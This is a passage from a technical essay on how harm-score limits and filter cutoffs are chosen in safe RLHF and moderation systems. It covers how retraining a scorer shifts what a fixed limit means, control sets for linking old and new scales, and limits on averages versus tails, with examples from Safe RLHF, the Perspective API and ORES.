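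Copying the limit makes sense here because it means unsafe behaviour in 2.5% of steps wherever the simulator and its settings are the same, so researchers can compare algorithms on equal terms. Nobody has to argue that 2.5% is acceptable, because no one gets hurt. Copying −3 or −4 from one language model project to another is much less useful, since the new cost model may give the same answers quite different scores.

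### Tolerable false alarms

Developers of harm filters, which block individual requests or answers, can instead start by deciding what share of harmless conversations they are willing to interrupt. They score a large sample of harmless conversations and put the cutoff where, say, only one in 200 exceeds it. This works even if the scores are only ordinal, because any rescaling that preserves their order moves the cutoff with them, and the filter still blocks the same conversations.

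Ji and colleagues report that a version of their filter that sorts content into safe and unsafe caught 93% of harmful content but also flagged 47% of harmless content. They call the 47% "low"; the existing filter they compared it with flagged 71%. A version trained on grades of severity caught 87% of harmful content and flagged 20% of harmless content. A general-purpose chatbot that interrupted even a fifth of harmless conversations would be hard to use, and commercial developers work with far lower false-alarm rates. In early 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its Constitutional Classifiers raised the refusal rate in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points.

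A cutoff chosen by its false alarm rate limits how much helpfulness is lost, but not how much harm gets through. If attackers get better at disguising their requests, the filter can miss more of them while the false alarm rate stays the same.

### The case for tuning

Many engineers would think it misguided to look for a justification for a threshold's value. On this view, the threshold is a setting that developers adjust until the results are right, as they already do with learning rates and many other training settings. The number needs no meaning of its own because developers check the outcomes separately, and a shift in the scale does no harm as long as they readjust the threshold.

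Safe RLHF is good evidence that an unexplained limit can still allow a large improvement. Dai and colleagues never explained their choice of −3, yet the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human raters also compared answers from the original and final models. The final model's Elo rating was 238 points higher for harmlessness and 364 points higher for helpfulness, which correspond to winning about 80% and 89% of comparisons with the original.

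The defence answers the complaint that the number is arbitrary, but it makes the justification depend on the outcome check. The baker knows what good bread is before turning the dial, whereas Dai and colleagues did not name an acceptable share of harmful answers in advance. Their 2.45% is therefore a result rather than a target they met. If the share had been 6%, their method would have given them no basis for deciding whether to tighten the limit.

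To be useful as a control, the limit must also have a known effect. Dai and colleagues did not train otherwise identical models with limits of −2, −3 and −4 and have people label the answers. The Llama series does vary the limit, but its reported scores come from the cost model itself, and the outside judge's ratings barely differed.

Developers who try ten limits and keep the one with the best result on a set of test prompts have partly fitted the limit to those prompts, so they need fresh prompts to measure how harmful the chosen policy is. The defence of tuning is therefore sound for developers who state a target, measure how the outcome responds to the limit, and test the final choice on new data. It gives little support to a limit tuned once and reported without those steps.

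### Letting the price set the limit

Instead of fixing a limit and accepting whatever it costs, developers can let the cost influence the limit. In resilient constrained learning, they start with the limit they would like and specify how much they object to each relaxation of it. If $u$ is the size of the relaxation and $h(u)$ is the penalty they assign to it, the problem becomes

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R] - h(u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d + u$$

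For each harm-score point, relaxing the limit slightly gains about $\lambda$ reward points and increases the penalty by about $h'(u)$, the penalty's slope. Relaxing the limit is worthwhile as long as $\lambda$ is larger than $h'(u)$, and the process stops where the two are equal.

The Llama series can illustrate this. Suppose the developers want a limit of −4.5 and choose the penalty $h(u) = u^2$, whose slope is $2u$. At −4.5 the multiplier is 17.373 and the slope is zero, so they relax the limit. At −4.25 the multiplier is 1.662 and the slope is 0.5, so they relax it further. At −4 the multiplier is 0.605 and the slope is 1, so they have relaxed it too far, because the slope now exceeds the multiplier. The final limit is therefore between −4.25 and −4.

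Letting the limit relax at a penalty avoids giving up a great deal of helpfulness to remove the last fraction of a point of harm. It also ensures that the limit can be met, if the penalty allows enough relaxation. The developers still have to choose the penalty, which amounts to deciding how many points of helpfulness a point of harm is worth. If the penalty's slope is constant, the method reduces to a fixed weight on harm, which did less well than an adjustable multiplier in Dai and colleagues' comparison. A fixed weight has the advantage of not depending on where zero lies on the harm scale, but it does depend on the units of both scores.

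Ji and colleagues capped the multiplier because they found that ordinary updates could make training collapse. In their training run, the multiplier rose quickly to the cap, stayed there while harm fell, and eventually dropped to zero. If the harm score had stayed above the limit, the cap would have kept the multiplier from rising, and the policy would have gone on violating the limit. A capped multiplier therefore enforces the limit only if the largest penalty it allows is enough to bring harm down to that limit, so anyone who reports the limit should also report the cap.

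### Many limits at once

Developers can also postpone choosing a limit. Some researchers train a single policy that takes the limit as an input, so the same robot controller can behave more or less cautiously on request. Language models can be given a similar range of behavior in simpler ways. Wei and colleagues train separate models with multipliers of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to show the available combinations of reward and harm. The system in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* needs no retraining, because a new limit only requires a new multiplier. Computing that multiplier takes about two minutes, even with the 10,000 resamples, once the sample answers and their scores are available.

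The control-knob approach is much easier to carry out properly with a range of policies. Developers could have people label a few hundred answers from the policy at each of several limits, then plot the share of harmful answers against the reward. Someone who has never heard of a harm score could then choose between, for instance, 4% harmful answers with more detailed help and 1% with more refusals. The number on the learned scale would only identify the chosen policy.

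## What happens to a limit when the scorer is retrained

Developers retrain a cost model when they collect new labels, revise the list of harms or switch to a newer base model. The retrained model gives different scores to the same answers, so an unchanged limit may allow more harm than before, or less.

In the simplest case, every new score is the old score times a positive number $a$, plus a constant $b$:

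$$C_{\text{new}} = a\,C_{\text{old}} + b$$

Averages change in the same way. A policy whose average was exactly $d$ now has an average of $ad + b$, so the limit must move from $d$ to $ad + b$ for the same policies to pass.

Suppose the limit was −3 and the new score is $0.6C + 0.5$. The limit should become $0.6 \times (-3) + 0.5 = -1.3$. If the developers leave it at −3, a policy passes only when $0.6C + 0.5 \le -3$, which requires an old average of −5.83 or lower. If the new score is instead $1.5C - 1$, leaving the limit at −3 makes it much looser.

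| New score | Correct new limit | Old-scale meaning of an unchanged −3 | Chance of a "harmful" label for one answer at that old score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.6C + 0.5$ | −1.3 | −5.83 | 0.3% |
| $1.5C - 1$ | −5.5 | −1.33 | 21% |

The last column assumes that safety labels anchored the old scale and that the old model was calibrated. Under those assumptions, the chance at −3 itself was 4.7%.

If the safety labels keep zero at the point where raters split evenly, then $b$ is 0, and a limit of zero stays correct however retraining changes the unit. A limit of −3 would still have to become $-3a$.

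### Why one translation is seldom enough

Scores can change even when the training data stay the same. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, used to run ORES, a service that estimated whether an edit was damaging. Wikimedia's *New models coming to ORES & notes (August 19th, 2016)* (2016) describes an edit whose score fell from 0.286 to 0.180 after retraining on exactly the same data, because the learning algorithm is partly random. That is a drop of 0.6 points on the Bradley–Terry model's scale.

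Retraining on new data changes scores by different amounts on different topics. Suppose half of the prompts are medical and half are abusive, and a retrained cost model doubles the scores of medical answers but leaves the scores of answers to abusive prompts unchanged. Before retraining, policy A averaged −1 on medical prompts and −5 on abusive ones, while policy B averaged −5 and −1, so both averaged −3 overall. After retraining, policy A averages −3.5 and policy B −5.5, so no new limit can give both the same margin, as the old one did.

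A change of raters could easily have this effect. If the new raters pay less attention to medical answers but notice insults as quickly as the old ones, only the gaps between medical answers shrink in Xing's model.

The most detailed test of such changes is *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026), which compares how older and newer versions of three language models graded the same machine-learning research proposals. It did not test harm scores. The newer Qwen model was more lenient than the older one by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma model was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and more lenient by 0.43 on those they had rated highest. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same grade, although its written comments still differed from proposal to proposal.

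Only the Qwen change looks much like the algebra above, and even there a single formula converts individual proposals' grades poorly. For both Qwen and Gemma, the best straight-line conversion from old grades to new ones accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how much each proposal's grade moved. Some of that variation is noise, since these models can grade the same proposal differently on a second run. But changing the version reordered the proposals more than rerunning the same version did.

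### The three cost models of Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model in each of their three rounds.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Weight of the squared-score penalty | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Pairs in the raters' order | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% |
| Answers on the correct side of zero | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |

The fall in the last row doesn't show that the later cost models were worse. In each round, raters judged answers from the latest policy. Safer policies and the provocative prompts added after round one probably produced more borderline answers, which are harder to classify.

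Scores probably moved closer to zero after the first round. If a calibrated model is right 95.62% of the time and all its scores are equally far from zero, that distance is 3.1 points. It would be 1.7 points at 84.54% and 1.8 at 85.88%. Real scores vary, and nobody has shown that these models are calibrated, so the figures only suggest how large the change could be. The new penalty also pulls scores towards zero. A score of −3 may therefore have been ordinary for a safe answer in round one and hard to reach in the later rounds.

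If the labels kept zero in place, the limit of −3 in round two was stricter than a limit of zero would have been. How strict it would have been on the first round's scale is unknown. The penalty stayed the same between the second and third rounds and the accuracies were similar, so −3 may have represented nearly the same level of harm in both, but those figures aren't enough to confirm it.

The training results don't settle the matter either, because Dai and colleagues changed other settings at the same time. For example, they raised the multiplier's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.04 after the first round.

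Dai and colleagues trained a "unified" cost model on equal amounts of data from all three rounds, then used it to score answers from the starting model and from each round's policy. The starting model's scores fell almost evenly on either side of zero, which fits the 53.08% of its answers that raters labelled harmful. The researchers couldn't have trained the policies with the unified model, because the earlier policies had to produce the later data first. But they could have used it afterwards to translate the limits, by scoring one fixed set of answers with it and with each round's model. That would show roughly what −3 had meant in each round on a common scale.

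### The Perspective API

The Perspective API, a free service that the Google subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017, provides a clear example of a fixed cut-off on a changing score. It gives a text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion.

Many researchers used the service with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from web pages. They gave a language model the first part of a sentence, called the prompt, and measured the toxicity of the model's continuation. The collection's creators had scored every prompt before September 2020. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues sent the same prompts through the service again and applied the same cut-off of 0.5 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023).

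| | Published scores | Scores in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Non-toxic prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Average prompt score | 0.29 | 0.19 |

The number of toxic prompts fell by 46%. (The paper's text gives 49%, which doesn't match its table.) About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went from non-toxic to toxic. The score for a sentence introducing an Indonesian football club dropped from 0.87 to 0.01, while the score for a prompt with a strong swear word rose from 0.11 to 0.89. No conversion that keeps the order of the old scores could produce both changes.

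The 46% probably exaggerates the effect on ordinary text. The collection contains 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, chosen by their old scores, although most web text is harmless. Choosing that many high-scoring sentences includes ones that the old model overrated, and these will tend to score lower with any new model.

However, scores also changed for language model outputs, which nobody had selected in this way. A method for making models less toxic, published months earlier, had a reported score of 33.2% for the worst of 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. Rescoring the same continuations gave 23.6%. Jigsaw had not announced anything that would explain the difference.

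The Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), a public benchmark, listed 37 models that its organisers had added at different times over about six months. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the models' outputs, the share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models and the rank for 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 10.7% toxic to 9.0% and rose from 35th place to 23rd. Under a limit of 10% toxic outputs, this model would have failed before the rescoring and passed afterwards, with the same outputs. A Microsoft model fell two places although its figure stayed at 9.6%.

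Rescoring only part of the data adds a further distortion. Most studies scored new continuations but kept the published scores to decide which prompts were toxic. Rescoring the prompts too made the models look more toxic, especially on toxic prompts. This is probably because the old "toxic" group contained thousands of prompts like the one about the football club, which are unlikely to provoke a toxic continuation.

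The service had become a standard instrument by then. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them and to remove toxic text from training data in 29. The cut-off varied between studies (0.7 was one value), often without explanation.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service and rules out direct help with migration. After that date, nobody will be able to use Perspective to rescore old texts or score new ones. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so that developers of later tools can at least compare their own scores with Perspective's on the same texts.

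### Warnings and frozen versions

Providers warn their users that scores may change. OpenAI says it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, so "custom policies that rely on category_scores may need recalibration over time". Jigsaw told users that scores could change without notice.

An upgrade can also change what a score is supposed to mean. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* says the new model's scores are calibrated to reflect how likely a text is to belong to a category. A customer who had picked a cut-off of 0.4 by trial and error on the old scores would have had no reason to expect it to work on the new ones.

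The simplest remedy is to freeze the scorer. Developers who have the weights of their cost model can keep using them and record which version each limit belongs to. Customers who use a provider's scorer need a version name that always refers to the same model. OpenAI's moderation service offers a dated version, "omni-moderation-2024-09-26", as well as "omni-moderation-latest", which can point to a new model at any time.

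A frozen scorer goes out of date. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) states that the tests of that version cover only datasets available at its release. Slurs, coded language and ways of getting round filters change. Providers also withdraw old versions. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of language models that grade essays, the researchers lost access to one model version halfway through.

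Some scorers produce different scores even when their own weights stay the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) deals with small harm detectors that read the internal state of a larger language model. When developers update the larger model, the detectors receive different inputs, so their scores change.

### Control sets

A control set is a fixed collection of texts that developers score again at every update. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend one for benchmarks like HELM. The organisers would rescore the set whenever they add a model, and if its scores have changed, they would rescore every earlier model too.

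Rescoring even a small set of items can reveal that the scorer has changed. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, rescoring the same 20 essays detected four of five shifts between model versions. The largest shift after an upgrade within one model family was 13% of the grading scale.

Deciding what to do about a change takes more texts. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 gradings on 48 proposals, some of them sound and some with known flaws. It checks for three problems in order:

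- If more than half of the grades are identical, or sound and flawed proposals get nearly the same grades, the new version is not fit for use.
- If the two versions order the proposals less consistently than either version does when run twice, the developers should regrade everything or keep the old version.
- If the order holds but more than 10% of proposals cross the cut-off, the developers should adjust the scale.

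The audit gave a sensible diagnosis for two later pairs of models, but a control set can understate or overstate the size of a change. Moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 made grades stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on the control proposals and by 0.73 on the wider pool. For Gemma, the change was 0.30 on the control proposals and 0.11 on the wider pool.

Filters that block individual texts can use a control set more directly, because their developers often care about an error rate. ORES let tools request a threshold by specifying the performance they needed. In an example from Wikimedia's *More/better model information and "threshold optimizations"*, a tool requests a threshold that catches at least 90% of damaging edits while leaving as few edits as possible to review, and the service returns 0.093. After the next retraining, the same request would return the threshold that meets those criteria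 for the new model.

*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) applies the idea to false alarms. Each release converts its raw scores so that a threshold at a given final score always flags the same share of harmless inputs. A customer who blocks at the score that flags 0.1% of harmless inputs can then keep that threshold when the model is updated. This works as long as harmless inputs stay much the same.

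### Linking the old scale to the new one

When the scorer is retrained, a limit on an average harm score needs an explicit conversion to the new scale. Exam boards face the same problem when this year's test has different questions from last year's. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that the boards link the two scales through questions that appear in both tests or through people who take both.

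For harm scores, a control set of answers can serve as the shared questions. Suppose the old and new cost models score the same 200 answers. The old scores average −1 with a standard deviation of 4, and the new ones average −0.1 with a standard deviation of 2.4. Matching the standard deviations gives $a = 2.4/4 = 0.6$, and matching the averages gives $b = -0.1 - 0.6 \times (-1) = 0.5$. An old limit of −3 becomes −1.3, as in the first example above.

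The result has a margin of error. If individual answers typically lie 1 point away from the line, 200 answers fix its height to within about 0.07 points, and 20 answers to within about 0.22. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) repeats the fit for many plausible values of the test questions' properties, so the final results include the uncertainty in the link. Developers could do the same and choose a limit near the strict end of the resulting range of limits.

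Linking assumes that the answers in the control set are, taken together, as harmful as they were before. A few may change if the changes cancel out, but a set full of slang or of medical advice that doctors have since abandoned will drift. The set must also resemble the answers to which the limit applies, in both topic and level of harm. Developers must keep the set out of the training data, or the new model will fit those answers unusually well and the link will not hold for other answers. Even a good link provides little information about the unusual answers that a policy may find when it trains against the new scores.

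If scores changed differently across topics, developers can fit a separate $a$ and $b$ for each topic, convert every new score back to the old scale, and keep the old limit. This requires enough control answers for each topic, and it can't correct changes in how answers rank within a topic.

*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) links scores through shared criteria instead of shared answers. A language model compared documents that a search engine might return for a query, which gave Bradley–Terry scores with a separate zero for each query. The model also answered the same five yes-or-no questions about every document, such as whether it directly answers the query. The researchers used these responses to estimate a shift and a stretch for each query's scores. The stretch varied about threefold between queries, so a one-point difference in score could mean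 a large difference in relevance for one query and a small one for another. Correcting for the shift and stretch raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795.

Harm scores trained only on comparisons can have a different zero for each prompt. Having a model answer set questions about each response could remove these differences. The questions might ask whether the response insults someone, or whether a reader could follow it to injure another person. They would have to mean the same thing for every prompt, and the model would have to apply the same standards after its next update.

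### When the new score is better

If the new cost model is more accurate, converting its scores back to the old scale to preserve an old limit could also preserve the old model's mistakes. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes a similar conflict in medicine and other fields, where an update that agrees more closely with its predecessor's correct outputs tends to improve less overall.

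The objection is right about the football club. Hardly anyone in 2020 would have called that sentence toxic, so the drop from 0.87 to 0.01 corrected an error. But if raters used to count vulgar language as harmful and the developers then tell them to ignore it, the scores of vulgar answers will fall because the standard has changed. The new scores will be more accurate only by the new standard.

Developers can tell whether an update corrected errors or changed the standard by having people label the answers whose scores moved most, once under the old instructions and once under the new ones. The update corrected errors if the labels under the old instructions agree with the new scores, and it changed the standard if only the labels under the new instructions do. *RADE* (2026), a framework for managing language model systems, similarly treats changed outcomes as cases to inspect, not as failures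 in themselves. Nobody seems to have done this relabelling for Perspective. Many of the prompts whose rating changed to non-toxic contain words such as "black", "white" and "sex", and without labels it is hard to tell how many of those changes were corrections.

Verdicts can also change because the bar and the ranking have both shifted. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) asked language models to rate research papers and to say where each paper ranks among others. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the higher of two ratings to papers it placed above the 42nd percentile. Later Opus versions raised that bar to between the 52nd and 58th percentiles, and the Opus versions also differed in how they ranked the papers. Two Gemini versions had almost the same bar, at the 60th and 62nd percentiles, but ranked the papers very differently.

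Even retraining that only corrects the scorer's mistakes can make an old limit wrong. Suppose a policy gives 1,000 answers and the old scorer flags 60 of them, of which 20 are harmful and 40 are false alarms. The developers cap flagged answers at 6%. The retrained scorer then flags only the 20 harmful answers. Under the same cap, the policy could now give 60 harmful answers per 1,000, three times as many as before. The developers should lower the cap to 2% if they want to keep harm at its previous level.

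Corrections also make old scores incomparable with new ones. After researchers fixed errors in a benchmark of office tasks, GPT-4's score rose from 49% to 57%, though the model had not changed. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) therefore compares only models tested on the corrected version.

Retraining can also improve a scorer on average while making it worse for some people. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) studies a hospital model that lists the patients most likely to need admission. A version trained with additional kinds of data caught 40.6% of the patients who were admitted, while a version retrained without that data caught 37.8%. Among patients without laboratory tests, however, the added data lowered the share caught from 22.6% to 4.9%. Setting separate thresholds for patients with and without tests restored that share to 22.4% and kept the overall figure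 at 40.1%. A retrained scorer could likewise have a lower overall error rate but miss more harm in one language or topic, so developers need to check the control set by group.

If developers want a stricter or looser standard, they can first link the old and new scales, then announce the change as a new limit. When European toxicologists cut the tolerable daily dose of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, the unit of dose stayed the same, so anyone could see how large the cut was.

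## Averages, tails and confidence bounds

A limit on harm applies to a summary of many scores, usually their average. Policies with the same average can differ greatly in how many harmful answers they give.

Suppose safety labels anchor the score and the cost model is calibrated, so that a single answer with a score of −3 has a 4.7% chance of a harmful label. All three policies below meet a limit of −3.

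| Scores of the policy's answers | Average score | Average of the worst 10% | Expected share of harmful labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at −3 | −3 | −3 | 4.7% |
| 90% at −4, 10% at +6 | −3 | +6 | 11.6% |
| 50% at −12, 50% at +6 | −3 | +6 | 49.9% |

In the second policy, nine answers at −4 offset one at +6. The third policy is extreme, but scores near −12 do occur, since the first-round Safe RLHF model averaged −11.64. By contrast, a policy whose answers all scored −2.5 would break the limit, although raters would label only 7.6% of them harmful.

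### Why safe answers offset harmful ones

Safe responses can offset harmful ones in the average because the learned score has no lower limit. In simulated robot tasks like those in Safety Gym, harm is measured by counting violations, so a perfect run scores zero and can't cancel a collision in another run. The average count times the number of runs is the total number of violations, which is a good reason to limit the average. A learned harm score can be negative, but a score of −12 doesn't mean negative harm. A very safe bread recipe lowers the average even though it does nothing for someone who followed dangerous advice about cleaning products.

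The average therefore also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a policy averages +2 on provocative prompts and −8 on everyday ones. It meets a limit of −3 if half the prompts are everyday ones, but if only 40% are, its average rises to −2 and it fails.

One remedy is to convert each score into a probability before averaging, as in the last column of the table. Pandit and colleagues' scores are already probabilities. Replacing an answer at −3 with one at −12 then lowers its probability by only about 4.7 percentage points, so very safe answers can do little to offset harmful ones. The drawback is that scores of 4 and 10 become 98.2% and almost 100%, so the average hardly distinguishes them, even if the second answer is much worse.

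One quality of an answer can also offset another. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) object in *RVPO* that training on the average of several rewards lets an answer's correctness make up for a serious safety failure. Their method penalises differences between the rewards.

### When scores understate the worst cases

The average of a learned cost can be wrong even when the cost model ranks every run correctly. Suppose a robot has 0, 5, 10, 15 and 100 collisions in five runs, and the limit is an average of 20. The true average is 26, so the robot fails. Learned costs of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 30 give the same ranking, and only the last run is still above 20, but the average is 12, so the robot passes. Neither comparisons between runs nor safe/unsafe labels would reveal the mistake.

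Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that Bradley–Terry training tends to produce this kind of error. True costs in robot tasks are often heavy-tailed, meaning that a few runs have far higher costs than the rest, because one collision tends to lead to others. Learned costs are more symmetric, and the Bradley–Terry formula helps explain why. Once the worst run scores 5 points above another, the predicted chance of the correct choice is already 99.3%. Widening the gap to 50 points would lower the loss by less than 0.01, so training does very little to move the worst run's score far enough from the others.

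Their remedy changes the label term for harmful items. In Safe RLHF that term is $-\log \sigma(C)$, and they replace it with

$$-\log \sigma(C - \delta)$$

where $\delta$ is a positive number, 1 in most of their experiments. They call the range from 0 to $\delta$ a dead zone. An unsafe run with a score of 1 used to have a predicted 73% chance of an unsafe label. Under the new term the figure is 50%, so training pushes the score up nearly twice as hard. The term for safe runs stays the same. While the policy trains, raters label some of its new runs, and the algorithm adjusts $\delta$ to bring the share of runs with scores above zero closer to the share that raters call unsafe.

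Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone gives the learned costs a heavier upper tail by showing that it raises the score of every unsafe run. Adding a constant to all the unsafe scores would have the same effect, so the proof doesn't show that the worst runs end up at the right distance from the others. The dead zone also moves the anchor. With $\delta$ at 1, the label terms alone place an evenly split item at 0.5 instead of 0.

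The experiments used simulated robots, for which the true cost is known. A program compared pairs of runs by their true cost, so every comparison was correct. Each method that learned a cost could use 20,000 comparisons. The researchers' own method used 18,000 before policy training and 2,000 during it. The table gives the average true cost on three navigation tasks, over five repetitions.

| Task | Limit | Trained on the true cost | Dead-zone method | Standard Bradley–Terry |
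|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.70 | 18.50 | 26.97 |
| Push | 35 | 36.17 | 34.86 | 41.85 |
| Button | 40 | 38.25 | 37.51 | 50.78 |

The standard method also broke the limit on two of three walking and running tasks. On Button, its learned cost averaged −0.51, below the learned limit of zero, but the true cost was 27% over the true limit. Its cost model was slightly more accurate on this task than the dead-zone model (82% against 80%), so accuracy did not indicate whether the limit held.

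Overestimating the cost is also a problem. A third method, which learns whether each step is safe, overestimated it so badly on Button that the robot had only 4.26 units of true cost but achieved almost nothing.

The better results depended on the 2,000 judgements collected during policy training as well as on the dead zone. When Li and colleagues left those judgements out, the true cost rose to 22.70 on Goal and 37.48 on Push, above both limits. The size of $\delta$ also matters, since a value of 0.1 helped only a little and a value of 2 made the robots too cautious.

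Harm from chatbot answers may well be heavy-tailed, since one answer that helps someone make a poison could do more damage than thousands of insults. But that harm can't be counted directly, as collisions can in a simulator. In a small trial with a Llama model, the dead-zone method and Safe RLHF had nearly the same average harm scores (−3.03 and −2.97), but their harmlessness win rates were 82.1% and 76.5%, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. The difference is consistent with a less harmful tail for the dead-zone method, but the trial didn't measure severe harm separately.

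### Limits on the worst answers

Developers can also limit the tail itself. The simplest way is to use a quantile, as in "at most 5% of answers may score above zero". This rule depends only on the order of the answers and the position of the boundary, so it suits a score whose intervals are unreliable. It would reject the second policy in the first table, which has 10% of its answers above zero. *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets users specify the improvement they want at any quantile. However, a quantile limit doesn't restrict how bad the answers beyond it are, so the 5% could score 1 or 20.

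Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, averages the scores beyond a quantile. At the 90% level, it averages the worst tenth of scores. The result is +6 for both the second and third policies, although the third gives about four times as many harmful answers. Spectral risk measures average all the scores but give more weight to the worse ones. If the weight rises in proportion to an answer's rank, the three policies get −3, −2.1 and +1.5, which puts them in the right order. Both measures depend on the gaps between the highest scores, which comparisons determine poorly.

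*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the full distribution of the new policy's harm scores with the reference model's. For example, one could sort 100 answers from each policy from least to most harmful and compare the scores rank by rank. If the new policy scores no higher at any rank, its least harmful answer, its median and its worst answer are all at least as good as the reference model's. Statisticians call this relation first-order stochastic dominance. It still holds if the scores are changed in any way that preserves their order, which makes it attractive for a learned scale.

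Because strict dominance is hard to train for, the method requires something weaker. Let $Q(q)$ be the score that a share $q$ of a policy's answers stay at or below. The training condition is

$$\int_0^1 \big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\text{new}}(q)\big)_+ \, dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

where the plus sign means that negative differences count as zero. The condition adds up the improvements and ignores the deteriorations. Suppose all the reference model's answers score 0, while 90% of the new policy's score −12 and 10% score +20. The improvements add up to 10.8, which satisfies a requirement of $\kappa = 10$, although the worst tenth became much worse. The average is only −8.8, so an ordinary limit of −10 would have rejected this policy.

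The paper acknowledges the gap. It proves that the chosen risk measure falls by at least $\kappa$ if no rank deteriorates, and says deteriorations should shrink towards zero as training proceeds. Putting all the weight on the worst tenth would catch the example above, because only improvements in that tenth would then count.

The experiments compared a small Qwen model trained with $\kappa = 10$ with a Safe RLHF model whose limit was −10. The two settings are comparable because the reference model averaged about zero. The cost model classified 93% of the Safe RLHF answers as safe, compared with 92% for the unweighted version of the new method and 97% for the version that concentrates on the worst tenth. This last version had a higher average harm score than Safe RLHF but a better tail, as intended.

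The evidence that doesn't rely on the cost model is weaker. On HarmBench, a set of prompts written to provoke harmful answers, GPT-4o-mini judged the worst-tenth version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of cases and more harmful in 24.9%. The 28.6% figure varied by about 8 points between training runs, so this difference could easily be due to chance. A version whose weights rise exponentially did better. It was judged less harmful in 28.0% of cases and more harmful in 19.9%.

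### Limits on every answer

The strictest option is to hold every answer to the limit, as Dai and colleagues first intended. This also makes the limit easiest to interpret. If every answer scores at most −3 and the model is calibrated, the expected share of harmful labels is at most 4.7%, however the scores are distributed below the limit.

A trained policy gives some probability to almost any text, so training alone can hardly ensure this. Pandit and colleagues state that their own training method limits the average, and they warn that a condition on every sample would make training brittle. Their fixed penalty removes a different average, the one over training steps. Training maximises

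$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda \max\big(\mathbb{E}[C] - d,\; 0\big)$$

with a constant $\lambda$. They prove that the best policy under this formula exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ if $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. If the excess were larger, the penalty would outweigh any reward, and a policy that met the limit would do better. The proof assumes that rewards are never negative. If they range from $-R_{\max}$ to $R_{\max}$, $\lambda$ must be twice as large.

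The guarantee is loose at practical settings. With rewards between 0 and 10, a weight of 30 ensures only that the average harm score, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds the limit by no more than 0.33. The researchers chose the weight by experiment instead of calculating it from the theorem. At 30, all the answers in their test scored as safe, but many became unhelpful. When they let the weight vary between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request) remained unsafe.

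They also trained policies with each combination of cost model and training objective, and had people judge the answers.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjustable multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| Pandit and colleagues | Adjustable multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| Pandit and colleagues | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

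Replacing the cost model raised the share of safe answers by 11 percentage points, while replacing the objective raised it by 6. Changing both raised it by almost 30. The prompts came from a collection the researchers had designed around the older cost model's weaknesses, so the gains may be smaller on other prompts.

Individual answers are easier to check after training. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) treats writing an answer as a series of decisions and imposes the safety constraint while the model writes. Pandit and colleagues generate several candidates and pick the one with the highest value of $R - \lambda \max(C - d, 0)$. If at least one candidate is within the limit $d$ and $\lambda$ is large enough, the chosen answer exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$. This guarantee covers a single answer, but it requires a safe candidate.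 If a model answers some prompt harmfully 90% of the time and generates ten candidates, all ten will be harmful in 35% of attempts, and the system should then refuse.

With ten candidates for each of 80 prompts, an expert judged 76 of the chosen answers safe and four unsafe. When the candidates came from Safe RLHF, 49 were judged safe. Generating more candidates may not help, because a larger pool is also more likely to contain a harmful answer that the cost model scores as safe. The researchers' analysis shows that errors in the scores can cause extra candidates to make results worse.

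### Testing the average on new prompts

Developers estimate an average from a sample of prompts, so a policy may meet the limit on that sample by luck. In their 2025 paper on high-confidence constraints, Chittepu and colleagues address this problem in two steps.

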